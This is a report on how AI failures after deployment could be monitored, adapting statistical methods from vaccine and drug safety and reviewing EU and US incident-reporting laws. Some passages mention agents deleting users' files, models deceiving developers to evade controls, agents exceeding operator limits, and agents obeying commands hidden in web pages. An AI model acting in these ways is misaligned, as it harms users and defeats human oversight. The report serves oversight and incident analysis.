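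Researchers at the Vaccine Safety Datalink found a similar reversal when they tested their monitoring system on old data. Earlier trials had led them to expect fewer seizures in children after a newer whooping cough vaccine than after the older one, but the raw data showed more. Davis explains that recorded seizures had risen over time, most likely because the health plans had become better at collecting data, which made the newer vaccine look worse. Once the researchers controlled for this trend, the newer vaccine appeared safer. AI monitoring would face the same problem at almost every release, since a new model version usually comes into use after the old one. If deployers improve their logging between releases, the new version will look worse than it is.

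Frequent updates also leave less data on each version. If the 200 deployers spread their month's work evenly over four versions, each version gets a million tasks, and the power to detect a doubled rate in one of them is 84%. If deployers also report only 5% of events, the power falls to 8%. Combining the versions does not help when only one is faulty, because the total number of events rises only from 40 to 50. The power is then about 41% even with complete reporting. Analysts may also combine versions by accident when two releases share a name, as with GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026.

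### Checking every week

If people were losing data, a central body would not want to wait until the end of the month to check for failures. But each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm. If an analyst tests each week's new data separately at a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. Testing the running total each week also raises the risk, but by less, because the tests share data.

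*Who Drifted* (2026) measured false alarms in software that monitors the quality of language models' answers. A standard test, rerun after every observation without correcting for the repeated testing, raised a false alarm on 75% of the unchanged data streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another.

Vaccine researchers use the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, to avoid this. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give the version for Poisson counts. At each look, the analyst takes the number of events observed so far, c, and the number expected without a fault, μ. If c is larger than μ, the analyst calculates:

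score = (μ − c) + c × ln(c/μ)

The score measures how much better the best-fitting higher rate explains the data than the normal rate does. The analyst decides in advance when to stop, for example when the expected number of events reaches 50. A computer then finds the threshold that the score has only a 5% chance of crossing before that point if the product has no fault. In this example, the threshold is 3.82.

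In the example, the expected count is about 10 events a week, so a limit of 50 expected events allows five weeks of monitoring. If 20 events occur in the first week, the score is (10 − 20) + 20 × ln 2 = 3.86, just enough for a signal. With 19 events, it would be 3.20, which is too low. A single test planned for the end of that week would have needed only 16 events. Monitoring requires four more because it allows the data to be checked at any time.

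Kulldorff and Silva find that a doubled rate triggers a signal after about nine expected events on average, and allowing longer monitoring changes this figure little. The pool in the example reaches nine expected events in less than a week. With 5% reporting it needs four and a half months, and a single deployer needs almost four years. Kulldorff and Silva also recommend requiring at least four observed events before a signal, because a single early event could otherwise trigger one. This requirement allows a lower threshold later, which can make detection faster and more likely.

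The older sequential test required researchers to choose in advance what size of increase to look for. Davis recalls a childhood vaccine for which that test signalled a doubled risk, but indicated no added risk when set to look for a 20% increase. Martin Kulldorff's version is called "maximised" because it estimates the increase from the data instead. The Datalink has since used it for weekly checks of several vaccines. Its weekly monitoring found that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox doubled the risk of seizures compared with separate injections. US health authorities then changed their advice for the first dose.

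MaxSPRT controls false alarms only if the expected count is right. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues checked this in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2023), using swine flu vaccinations from 2009–10 and 93 conditions the vaccine could not plausibly cause, such as a bruised toe. They tested each condition monthly for nine months against its rate in the previous year. Without any correction, 28% of the tests they could run gave a false alarm. MaxSPRT reduced this to 18%. The rate fell to about 5% only when they also used the results for these conditions to estimate how far off the expected counts tended to be.

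When Schuemie and colleagues instead compared each person's weeks after vaccination with the same person's other weeks, the false-alarm rate was about 4% before any correction. A good comparison group thus reduced false alarms more than a sophisticated test did. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be comparing the same deployer's results on the same kind of task before and after an update. A central body could also track problems that the model can't cause, such as power cuts. If reports of those also rise after an update, people are probably just reporting more.

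Newer methods replace p-values with e-values, which work like the winnings from a series of bets against the assumption that nothing has changed. If that assumption is true, the chance that the bettor's money ever reaches 20 times the starting stake is at most 5%, however often anyone checks. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) recommends e-values for continuous monitoring, partly because an analyst can average several of them without a further correction. The guarantee still depends on assumptions about the data. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026), a detector from this family raised an alarm in all 135 runs on real forecasting data, at every threshold tested. The paper recommends publishing the alarm rate on clean data alongside any such guarantee. Schuemie and colleagues run a similar check using outcomes that the treatment is not believed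 to cause, such as bruised toes.

### Screening a thousand failure types

The example so far assumes that the central body knows which failure to look for. To find new failures, it would have to test for many types at once. Suppose it tracks 1,000 types of failure, each of which normally occurs once in 100,000 tasks, and a new model version doubles the rate of ten of them. At the original threshold of 52 events, it would find all ten but also raise about 38 false alarms every month.

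The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. Each type may then cause a false alarm in only 0.005% of months, which raises the threshold to 68 events.

| Data for one month | Alarm at | Expected false alarms | Expected faults found, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events | 52 | 38 | 10 |
| All events, corrected | 68 | 0.03 | 9 |
| 5% of events reported | 6 | 16 | 2 |
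| 5% of events reported, corrected | 10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

With complete data, the correction removes nearly all the false alarms and misses about one of the ten real faults, but with 5% reporting it leaves almost no chance of finding any of them. A central body that gets only scattered reports would have to choose between missing most faults and investigating about eight false alarms for every real fault.

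Waiting for more data makes this trade-off less severe. Dai and colleagues show that, in a sequential test, correcting for multiple tests adds to the expected wait only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tests. They replayed US reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination and tested 29 groups by age and sex. With the correction, one of their tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, by 23 March 2021. But they had already chosen heart inflammation as the outcome to test. They suggest that case studies doctors published in early 2021 would have led an analyst to choose it. A new kind of AI failure may have no such early warning.

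Dolin and colleagues point to methods that limit the share of alarms that are false, rather than the chance of any false alarm. These suit a body that can tolerate investigating some false alarms. Another option is to screen loosely, then use the next month's data to retest whatever stands out. With complete data, this would reduce the 38 false alarms in the example to one or two and keep nearly all ten real faults. But retesting adds a month's delay, during which users go on losing data and the developer may replace the version under test.

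The number of false alarms to accept depends on how much harm the failure does. A central body might investigate dozens of false alarms to catch a fault that kills patients, but not to catch one that misformats invoices. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that monitoring systems set and document tolerances for both false alarms and missed failures. False alarms are easy to count once investigators have closed their cases. Missed failures leave no record, so the central body would have to estimate them, for instance by adding simulated failures to old data and checking how many its tests find.

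## How pooled reports are tested for unusual patterns

Drug regulators seldom know how many people took a drug or how many of them it harmed, but they have tens of millions of reports from people who suspected that a drug caused harm. Over several decades, they have developed a routine for finding warning signs in those reports.

### From a suspected reaction to a new warning

Suppose a patient taking afatinib, a lung cancer drug, notices that her eyelashes have grown unusually long. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which coordinates drug safety monitoring in the EU, says people should report a suspected side effect even if they don't know whether the medicine caused it, and even if the leaflet already lists it (*Reporting suspected side effects*, 2026).

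A valid report requires little evidence. Ball and Dal Pan (2022), in *“Artificial Intelligence” for Pharmacovigilance*, list four elements that oblige a company to file one with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA): an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a reaction, and a suspect product. Nobody has to show that the drug caused the reaction. The FDA receives nearly two million reports a year from industry and several hundred thousand more directly from the public.

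A patient may write that her lashes won't stop growing, while her doctor writes "trichomegaly". A coder has to give both the same label, or a computer will count them as different reactions. Regulators use MedDRA, an international medical vocabulary, for these labels. *Analysis of interstitial lung disease in pharmacovigilance databases* describes its five levels, which run from very specific terms to whole organ systems, and its ready-made groups of related terms for broad or narrow searches. A second dictionary standardises drug names.

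A patient, her doctor and the manufacturer may all report the same reaction, which creates duplicates. In 2025 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) checked 202,820 pairs of possible duplicates in EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected drug reactions, and created 106,666 master reports from duplicated data, according to its *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). The agency also searches medical journals on behalf of manufacturers, so that companies whose drugs share an ingredient do not each enter the same published case.

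Software then searches the cleaned reports for unusual combinations of drug and reaction. In 2025 it produced 14,555 statistical summaries covering 2,799 substances, at intervals of one, three or six months. EMA staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail that year. About two-thirds came from the database, and most of the rest came from scientific journals.

A reviewer considers whether the reaction began after the patient took the drug, and whether an illness or another medicine could explain it. Ball and Dal Pan write that this assessment still depends mainly on expert judgement. It also depends on the information in the report, which is often sparse. *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases* found that the US and Canadian reports it examined were 30% complete, compared with 51% for Danish ones. It also cites a US study that checked four basic fields,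 such as age and date. Reports sent directly by patients and health professionals were complete 86% of the time, compared with 41% for those from manufacturers.

EMA closed 894 of the 1,201 potential signals, kept 99 under observation and was still working on 175 at the end of the year. It passed the remaining 33 to its safety committee, which also assessed 27 from national regulators. Of these 60 signals, 26 led to new product information. One was eyelash growth in patients taking afatinib. Another concerned the prostate cancer drug enzalutamide, which can cause falsely high readings in a blood test for the heart drug digoxin. The committee decided that routine monitoring was enough for 12 signals, and 21 were still open. The remaining signal led to a formal EU review of a chikungunya vaccine, after older people who had received it needed hospital treatment.

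A scheme that let manufacturers search the EU database themselves contributed little to this process. Between 2018 and 2025, they sent in 61 separate signal notifications through the scheme. Regulators considered 13 valid, and only one reached the safety committee. Manufacturers can also raise concerns in their regular safety reports, so these figures don't measure all their efforts. Still, the figures suggest that a central body should not expect AI developers to find most signals for it.

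The FDA publishes potential signals before it knows whether the drug is responsible. Its quarterly list, *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, includes a warning that a listed drug may not carry the risk. After an evaluation, the agency may do nothing, change the label, require a programme to manage the risk, gather more data, or have the drug taken off the market. Early publication lets doctors watch for a problem, but it also casts suspicion on some harmless products.

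### Millions of reports, and the reactions they miss

The largest collection is VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database in Uppsala. It held about 42.4 million reports at the end of 2025, according to *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026). EudraVigilance, the EU database, counts each follow-up as a separate report, so its 31.3 million reports covered 17.9 million cases.

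The FDA's Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) held 32.8 million reports on 11 March 2026, when the agency moved its data to a new platform, as Lakhan (2026) reports in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring System*. Panajotovikj and Mestres give a lower figure, 26.3 million for the end of 2025, perhaps because the two counts treat repeated reports on one case differently. They also found about 11.1 million reports that appear in both FAERS and VigiBase, so adding the two databases together would count many patients twice.

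Most reactions never reach any of these databases. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a systematic review that estimated under-reporting at about 94%, based on comparisons with hospitals and medical practices that monitored patients for reactions. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, show how to measure under-reporting for a single product. They compared the number of reactions reported per 10,000 daily doses sold with the number found per 10,000 doses in a study that followed patients.

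Severe reactions also go unreported. Canadian hospitals recorded 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening loss of skin, over six years, but only 4% reached the national reporting programme. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 72% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. The two studies covered slightly different conditions, but the reporting rates differ far too much for a regulator to correct every count by the same factor.

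*Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* lists several influences on reporting besides media attention, including how severe the reaction is, whether doctors already know of it, how new the drug is, and changes in the law. According to the study, it is impossible to work out how much each contributes.

### Comparing shares of reports

Disproportionality analysis compares the share of one product's reports that concern a given problem with the same share for other products, so analysts don't need to know how many people use each product. If people report every reaction to a drug half as often as they should, the drug's total reports and its reports of each reaction both halve, and each reaction's share stays the same.

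The calculation works the same way for AI. Suppose a central body holds 600 reports about model A, 30 of which concern deleted files, and 5,000 reports about other AI models, 50 of which also do.

| | Deleted files | Other problems | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | a = 30 | b = 570 | 600 |
| Other models | c = 50 | d = 4,950 | 5,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

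PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = (30 ÷ 600) ÷ (50 ÷ 5,000) = 5% ÷ 1% = 5

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds, which here means the number of deleted-file reports for each report on anything else:

ROR = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = (30 ÷ 570) ÷ (50 ÷ 4,950) ≈ 5.2

The two ratios are close when the problem accounts for a small share of reports. The 95% confidence interval for the ROR runs from 3.3 to 8.3, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. A common rule of thumb in drug safety requires at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. The chi-squared value measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, and for Model A it is about 60. An analyst would treat this as a signal and start reading the 30 reports.

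A ratio based on one or two reports is much less reliable than one based on many. To calculate the expected number of reports for a given model and problem, analysts multiply the number of reports about the model by the number about the problem, then divide by the total number of reports. Suppose the expected number of deleted-file reports for a little-used model is 0.05, and one arrives. That is 20 times the expected number, but a single careless user could have produced it. Across thousands of combinations of models and problems, flukes like this would fill the top of any list ranked by the ratio.

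Bayesian versions begin with the assumption that a combination is ordinary, with a ratio of 1, and move away from it only as far as the data justify. A simple version, on which the Uppsala centre bases its own measure, adds half a report to both numbers:

shrunk ratio = (observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5)

With one report against 0.05 expected, shrinkage lowers the ratio from 20 to 2.7. With 100 reports against 5 expected, the ratio falls only from 20 to 18. For model A, the expected number is 600 × 80 ÷ 5,600, or about 8.6, and the ratio barely changes, from 3.5 to 3.4. The initial ratio is below 5 because the comparison now includes model A's own reports. The drawback is that shrinkage also lowers the ratio for the first few reports of a real, new failure.

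None of these numbers measures risk. Suppose model A ran 60 million tasks in the period and the other models ran 50 million. The reported rate would then be 0.5 deletions per million tasks on model A and 1 per million on the others. Model A's reported deletion rate is half that of the others, but its PRR is 5 because its users report so few other problems. Even the reported rate would be misleading if users of one model were more likely to report a deletion.

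Raw report counts don't measure a drug's risk. Lakhan warns that they reflect how many people take a drug, how long it has been on sale and how readily people report. In Lakhan's count of FAERS products, the arthritis drug Humira has the most reports, with 662,612, but aspirin is also in the top ten. Mass litigation over the heartburn drug Zantac may have added to its 356,186 reports. To estimate actual risk, regulators use medical records and insurance claims, for example through the FDA's Sentinel network.

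Disproportionality analysis can also miss a real fault. Suppose model B deletes a celebrity's files, and the news prompts 400 more reports of deletions by model B. Deleted files now account for 450 of the 5,400 reports on models other than A, or 8.3%. Model A's PRR falls from 5 to 0.6, although model A has not changed. Drug analysts call this masking, and an EMA working group has studied whether the large number of COVID-19 reports caused it. An analyst who suspects masking can leave out model B and recalculate. Leaving out one model would not help if all the leading models had the same fault, which is a real possibility given how often Kim and colleagues found language models making the same mistakes.

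### Testing for over-represented groups

In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai and colleagues compare the people who report a problem with the people who use the product. If law firms account for 10% of a model's use but send 30% of the reports about it, either the model fails law firms more often or law firms report problems more readily.

For each group, the analyst needs its share of the people who use the system, μ₀, and its share of the reports, μ. The analyst then chooses a factor β and tests whether

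μ > β × μ₀

With β = 1.75, the law firms would have to send significantly more than 17.5% of reports. The test requires only each group's share of use, not the total amount, but FAERS doesn't provide even the shares.

The next step is to rule out, as far as possible, that the group merely complains more. Dai and colleagues define a report-to-incidence ratio, ρ, as the number of reports divided by the number of harmful events. False reports count too, so ρ can exceed 1. For a group G, its over-representation among reports has two components:

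μ ÷ μ₀ = relative risk × (ρ_G ÷ ρ)

Relative risk here means the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. If the group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the average, then

relative risk ≥ β ÷ b

If no group over-reports by more than 25% (b = 1.25), a group that passes the test at β = 1.75 must have a rate of harm at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. But if lawyers report twice as readily as other users, the same result shows only that their rate of harm is at least 1.75 ÷ 2 = 0.875 times the average, which is no evidence of extra harm. A central body could estimate b by following a sample of users closely, much as Contreras-Salinas and colleagues did with eye medicines.

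Dai and colleagues also derive a bound on the absolute rate of harm. Let t be how often harmed members of the group report and f how often unharmed members do, both relative to the average reporting rate of the whole population. If t is greater than f, then

rate of harm ≥ (β − f) ÷ (t − f)

With β = 1.5, t = 2 and f = 1, at least half the group must have suffered harm. This bound is usually too demanding to be practical for a rare failure, because tiny errors in f would outweigh the real rate. It still helps in choosing β, because any group that passes the test at β = f must include some people with real harm.

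Reports arrive one at a time, so the method checks every group after each report. The simpler of the two procedures counts the group's reports and raises an alarm when the count reaches

limit = n × β × μ₀ + C × √(2.07 × n × ln[k × (2 + log₂ n)² ÷ α])

Here n is the number of reports so far, k is the number of groups, and α is the largest acceptable chance of ever flagging any group wrongly. The first part of the limit is the number of reports the group could send without exceeding β. The second part allows for chance, repeated checks and the number of groups. A strict version sets C to 0.5, and its guarantee holds for any number of reports. An approximate version sets C to √[β × μ₀ × (1 − β × μ₀)], which is smaller and gives earlier alarms, but its guarantee holds only for large numbers of reports. Suppose there are 29 groups, α is 10%, and a group makes up 10% of users. At β = 2, the group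 could send 20 of the first 100 reports without exceeding β. The strict version would flag it at 43 of those 100 reports, and the approximate version at 39.

The other procedure is a betting test that uses e-values to bet that reports will come from the group more often than β × μ₀ allows. In the same example, with a stake of 0.5, each report from the group multiplies the money by 1.4 and each other report multiplies it by 0.9. If the group sends 20% of reports, the bet is fair, because 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1. If it sends 40%, the money grows by about 7% per report. The alarm goes off when the money reaches k ÷ α = 290 times the starting sum, which takes about 80 reports at that pace. The real test adjusts the stake as reports come in.

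### Heart inflammation and mortgages

Dai and colleagues replayed US reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination in their original order and ran three versions of the test on the same 29 groups. At β = 2, which allows for a group that sends false reports at up to twice the average reporting rate, every version flagged men aged 18 to 29 first.

| Test, at β = 2 | Men aged 18–29 flagged after | Males aged 12–17 flagged after |
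|---|---|---|
| Count, approximate | 34 reports (22 February 2021) | 256 reports (10 May) |
| Betting | 61 reports (23 March) | 241 reports (8 May) |
| Count, strict | 69 reports (28 March) | 530 reports (30 May) |

The boys came later partly because US regulators did not authorise a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until May. Raising β to 3 delayed the alarm for young men to between 70 and 111 reports. The order of the reports also mattered. When Dai and colleagues shuffled them 100 times, the approximate count flagged a group within 100 reports in every shuffle, the betting test in about 80, and the strict count in about 20.

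These dates make the method look better than it is, because the analysis was retrospective and the researchers already knew which condition to look for. Young men also develop myocarditis more often than most people even without vaccination, so they might have been somewhat over-represented in reports about a harmless vaccine too. The result shows that a few dozen reports can be enough to identify who is most affected by a known problem.

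The mortgage test was harder. A 2021 news investigation by The Markup had found that US lenders rejected applicants from some racial groups more often than other applicants with similar finances. Dai and colleagues took 2019 records of about 183,000 applicants to three of the largest lenders and divided them into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a rejection as harm if the applicant had a healthy ratio of debt to income. Nobody had filed reports, so they simulated reports under three assumptions about which rejected applicants would complain. The table gives the average number of reports before the first alarm, followed by the flagged group's true relative risk.

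| Who reports most | Approximate count, β = 1.2 | Betting, β = 1.2 | Betting, β = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with healthy finances | 85; risk 1.62 | 638; risk 1.70 | 16,425; risk 1.98 |
| All rejected applicants equally | 69; risk 1.59 | 519; risk 1.65 | 9,977; risk 1.89 |
| People with poor finances | 60; risk 1.50 | 403; risk 1.65 | 4,629; risk 1.76 |

Misleading reports triggered the alarm sooner, but it tended to point to a less severely harmed group. Tests with a higher β found worse harm but took much longer. The strict count was even slower, and at β = 1.8, with reports mainly from people with healthy finances, it raised no alarm within 40,000 reports in any of 100 runs. When two groups have the same relative risk, all the tests tend to find the larger one first, so harm to a small group of users would take longer to detect.

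The flagged groups did suffer more of the harm in question, even when most reports came from people with poor finances. The method worked in that scenario because the real disparities were large, and the mathematical guarantee contributed little. One group's report-to-incidence ratio was 2.7 times the average, so an alarm at β = 1.2 guaranteed only a relative risk of at least 1.2 ÷ 2.7 = 0.44. The simulation also made the test easier by assuming that people with the same finances were equally likely to report whatever their race, sex or age. And because the measure counts rejected applicants with healthy finances as a share of all applicants, a group could score highly partly because more of its members had healthy finances.

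### What carries over to AI

A central body for AI could copy much of this routine, including the low bar for reports, the removal of duplicates and the comparison of shares. Dai and colleagues suggest that their test could also compare batches of a medicine, rather than groups of people, to find a badly made one. For a coding agent, the groups could be runs with different settings. Suppose runs with full access make up 10% of tasks but 60% of reports of deleted files. Even if users who grant full access are twice as likely as the average user to report a deletion, the relative risk would be about 6 ÷ 2 = 3, provided there are enough reports to rule out chance.

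Coding would be harder, because AI has no agreed vocabulary of failures like MedDRA. One coder might file the July 2026 deletions under "data loss", which could mix two faults. Another might separate the wiped personal folders from the wiped database, which could leave too few reports of either. Inconsistent coding is worse. If model A's deployers file 20 of its 30 deletions under "agent exceeded its permissions", and nobody else uses that label, the PRR for deleted files falls from 5 to 1.7, below the usual threshold.

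Software could do the coding. Ball and Dal Pan reviewed industry tests of such software, which measured accuracy with the F1 score. A score of 1 means the software found every relevant item and nothing else. Scores ranged from 0.36 for finding the sentences that described a reaction to 0.91 for identifying the reporter's occupation. Those tests date from 2022 or earlier, and current language models would very probably do better. But a central body would have to recode its old reports whenever it changed the coding model, because a change in how reports are coded could otherwise look like a new product failure.

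Analysts can sometimes spot a new theme before anyone has agreed on a name for it. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai and colleagues describe an analysis of Reddit's ChatGPT forum, where posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support increased substantially after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Analysts could have noticed this increase almost as it happened, but without usage data they could not have determined from the posts how common such use was or whether the new model had caused the increase.

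Drug reports also concern products whose ingredients do not normally change under the same name. The EU's product dictionary has more than 1.4 million entries, which record details such as each medicine's manufacturer, strength and form. An AI model, by contrast, can change overnight and keep its name. OpenAI released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o quietly, according to Dai and colleagues, so a user who wanted to report the exact version might not have known there was a new one.

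An unannounced update can weaken a signal when reports from before and after it are pooled. Suppose that model A's developer changed it shortly before the last 50 of its 600 reports, and that 25 of the 30 deletion reports are among those 50. Deletions then made up 5 of the 550 reports before the update, or 0.9%, which is normal for other models, and half of the reports after it. The PRR of 5 for the year combines reports on an ordinary version with reports on one whose PRR is 50. Reports with exact times would let an analyst find when the deletion rate rose, but only the developer could confirm what had changed in the model.

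Causation can be harder to judge for an AI failure than for a drug reaction. A file deletion may result from the model, the user's instruction, the software that connects the model to a computer, or all of them together. But investigators can run a test that is rarely possible in medicine. They can restore a copy of the files in a sandbox, replay the transcript up to the moment before the deletion, and let the model continue as often as needed to see whether it deletes them again. Doctors sometimes give a patient the suspect drug again to see whether the reaction returns, but they can't ethically do so after a dangerous reaction.

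Suppose a new version deletes the folder in 10 of 200 replays, and the previous version never does. By the rule of three, the previous version's failure rate in these replays is probably below 1.5%, compared with about 5% for the new one. The investigator can change one thing at a time, such as the user's instruction or the level of access, and see whether the deletions stop. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 ordinary tasks may occur often enough under specific conditions to be studied in an afternoon.

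Replays can mislead if investigators choose only transcripts in which the new version failed. Each version may have its own weak spots, and a test built from the new version's will make the old one look better. A fair comparison would also replay old failures on the new version and include a random sample of ordinary tasks. Even then, a replay can show that a model tends to issue a harmful command, but not how much harm the command did or how often users get into that situation.

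To run the check, an investigator would also need more than the conversation text, including the deployer's hidden instructions, the files and tool results that the model saw, and the model's exact settings. Deployers may have deleted these or regard them as confidential. The developer must also keep the suspect version available, because without it nobody outside the company can repeat the failure on the model that caused it.

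## What the law requires to be reported, and to whom

A drug company must report a suspected reaction even when nobody has shown that its drug caused it. AI laws require a report only when one of a few listed grave outcomes occurs, and the duty usually falls on the company that supplied the model or the finished system. As of December 2026, the EU and California have such rules in force for the most capable models, and New York and Illinois will follow in January. No US federal law clearly requires a report, so federal agencies rely on companies to report voluntarily.

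| Regime | Who reports | Deadline | Recipient | Who combines the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | The system's provider; deployers must alert the provider and the authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | National authorities notify the European Commission, which has no duty to search for patterns |
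| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | The developer | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | The Commission's AI Office | Nobody has a duty to |
| California, SB 53 | The developer of a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | The same office, in an anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | The developer of a frontier model | 72 hours | State authorities | New York plans an annual report |
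| US federal practices of October 2026 | Any organisation that chooses to | None that binds | NIST, NSA and CISA | Nobody has a duty to |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act sets its most detailed monitoring rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses whether someone can repay a loan. Most duties fall on the system's provider, meaning the company that sells the finished product under its own name. That company often did not train the model the product runs on. If ten firms sell recruitment tools that run on the same language model, the Act treats them as ten providers with ten products.

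Article 72 comes closest to requiring outcome data. Each provider must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on how its system performs throughout its life, including data from deployers, to check that it still complies with the Act. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system, inform the provider where relevant, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The ten recruitment firms would therefore each collect their own data. Nobody has to compare these data or send them to the company that trained the model, so nobody might notice if all ten tools wrongly rejected the same applicant.

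Article 73 requires the provider to report "serious incidents". Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An incident counts whether the AI system led to the harm directly or indirectly. The provider must report as soon as it has established that a causal link is reasonably likely, and in any case within the deadlines in the table. It may send an incomplete report first. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could spoil a later investigation of the cause. This restriction also helps anyone who wants to replay the failure.

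A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Reports go to the authorities in the country where the incident happened, which must notify the Commission at once. The Commission could therefore collect reports from across the EU, but Article 73 does not require it to look for patterns in them.

Article 88 of the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of certain non-serious incidents. Article 90 requires the European Commission to set up systems that search the pooled reports for trends and signals. A sepsis alarm like Epic's would probably count as a medical device in Europe, so these rules would apply to it. They would not cover a recruitment tool, and the AI Act has no equivalent of either article.

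The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, gives the same December 2027 date for the assessments of effects on fundamental rights that some deployers must prepare.

### The most powerful general-purpose models

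Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which already applies, covers developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a status the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. These developers must track and document serious incidents and report relevant information about them to the AI Office without undue delay. The article places no duty on deployers. A law firm that uses such a model to draft contracts, which is not a high-risk use, does not have to tell anyone when the model fails.

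The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out a procedure for complying with this article. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply. An initial report is due within two days for incidents affecting critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and fifteen for the other harms. Developers must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. They should also look for incidents in media reports, social media and incident databases, and tell deployers and users how to report one.

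Under the code, developers should also include any pattern from their own monitoring that seems connected to a serious incident, such as aggregate data on near misses. A central body would want this information, but the code calls for it only when there has been a serious incident. If a model nearly wipes a thousand databases and backups save them all, the code does not require a report.

### California, New York and Illinois

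California's SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which the law defines in four ways:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
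- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Harm that builds up from many mild events does not count, however large the total.

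Only the fourth definition can apply before anyone has been harmed. Sidhu and colleagues observe that the clause on deception determines whether an event that has not yet harmed anyone is reportable.

Members of the public can use the same reporting channel. California's Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. From January 2027, it must publish a yearly anonymised and aggregated summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Because the reporting requirement is so narrow, the first summaries may cover very few incidents.

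New York's RAISE Act originally tied reporting to 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the final version adopts California's definition. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315 uses essentially the same definition, and that the New York and Illinois laws both shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced a new unit in the state's Department of Financial Services that would oversee developers and publish annual reports.

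All three states' laws target the companies that train the largest models. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that this leaves out open models, whose weights are public. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a worm (a program that copies itself between computers) and let it change strategy as it spreads. If a criminal released such a worm, or a deployer's own copy of a small open model failed, there might be no frontier developer with a duty to report it. SB 53 encourages reports about smaller models but does not require them.

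### The federal definition of a control incident

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies, NIST (technical standards), the NSA (intelligence) and CISA (civilian network security), published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take, and in doing so compromise the explicit or implicit limits that their operator set to define the task or to keep humans in charge. The incident can occur in development, testing or ordinary use, and counts even if nobody outside the company notices any effect.

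The word "uninstructed" excludes attacks. If a hacker hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed and do not regard them as the primary cause of a control incident. A central body that pooled these reports would need to know which cases companies had excluded for this reason, because agents that obey hidden commands too readily may also share a fault.

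A control near miss is an event that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident but did not become one. This definition is far broader than any of the mandatory triggers. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that the document opens channels for companies to share both kinds of event with the three agencies. He expects that these reports together could show which control failures recur and which safeguards stop them.

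That is plausible, but voluntary reports would be hard to compare, because companies with better monitoring would find more near misses and more honest companies would report more of those they found. The definition also concerns agents that exceed their limits, but an agent can fail while staying within them, as when an AI scribe writes the wrong dose into a patient's notes. The document mainly addresses companies that train or test agents, although it says the practices may also apply to deployers.

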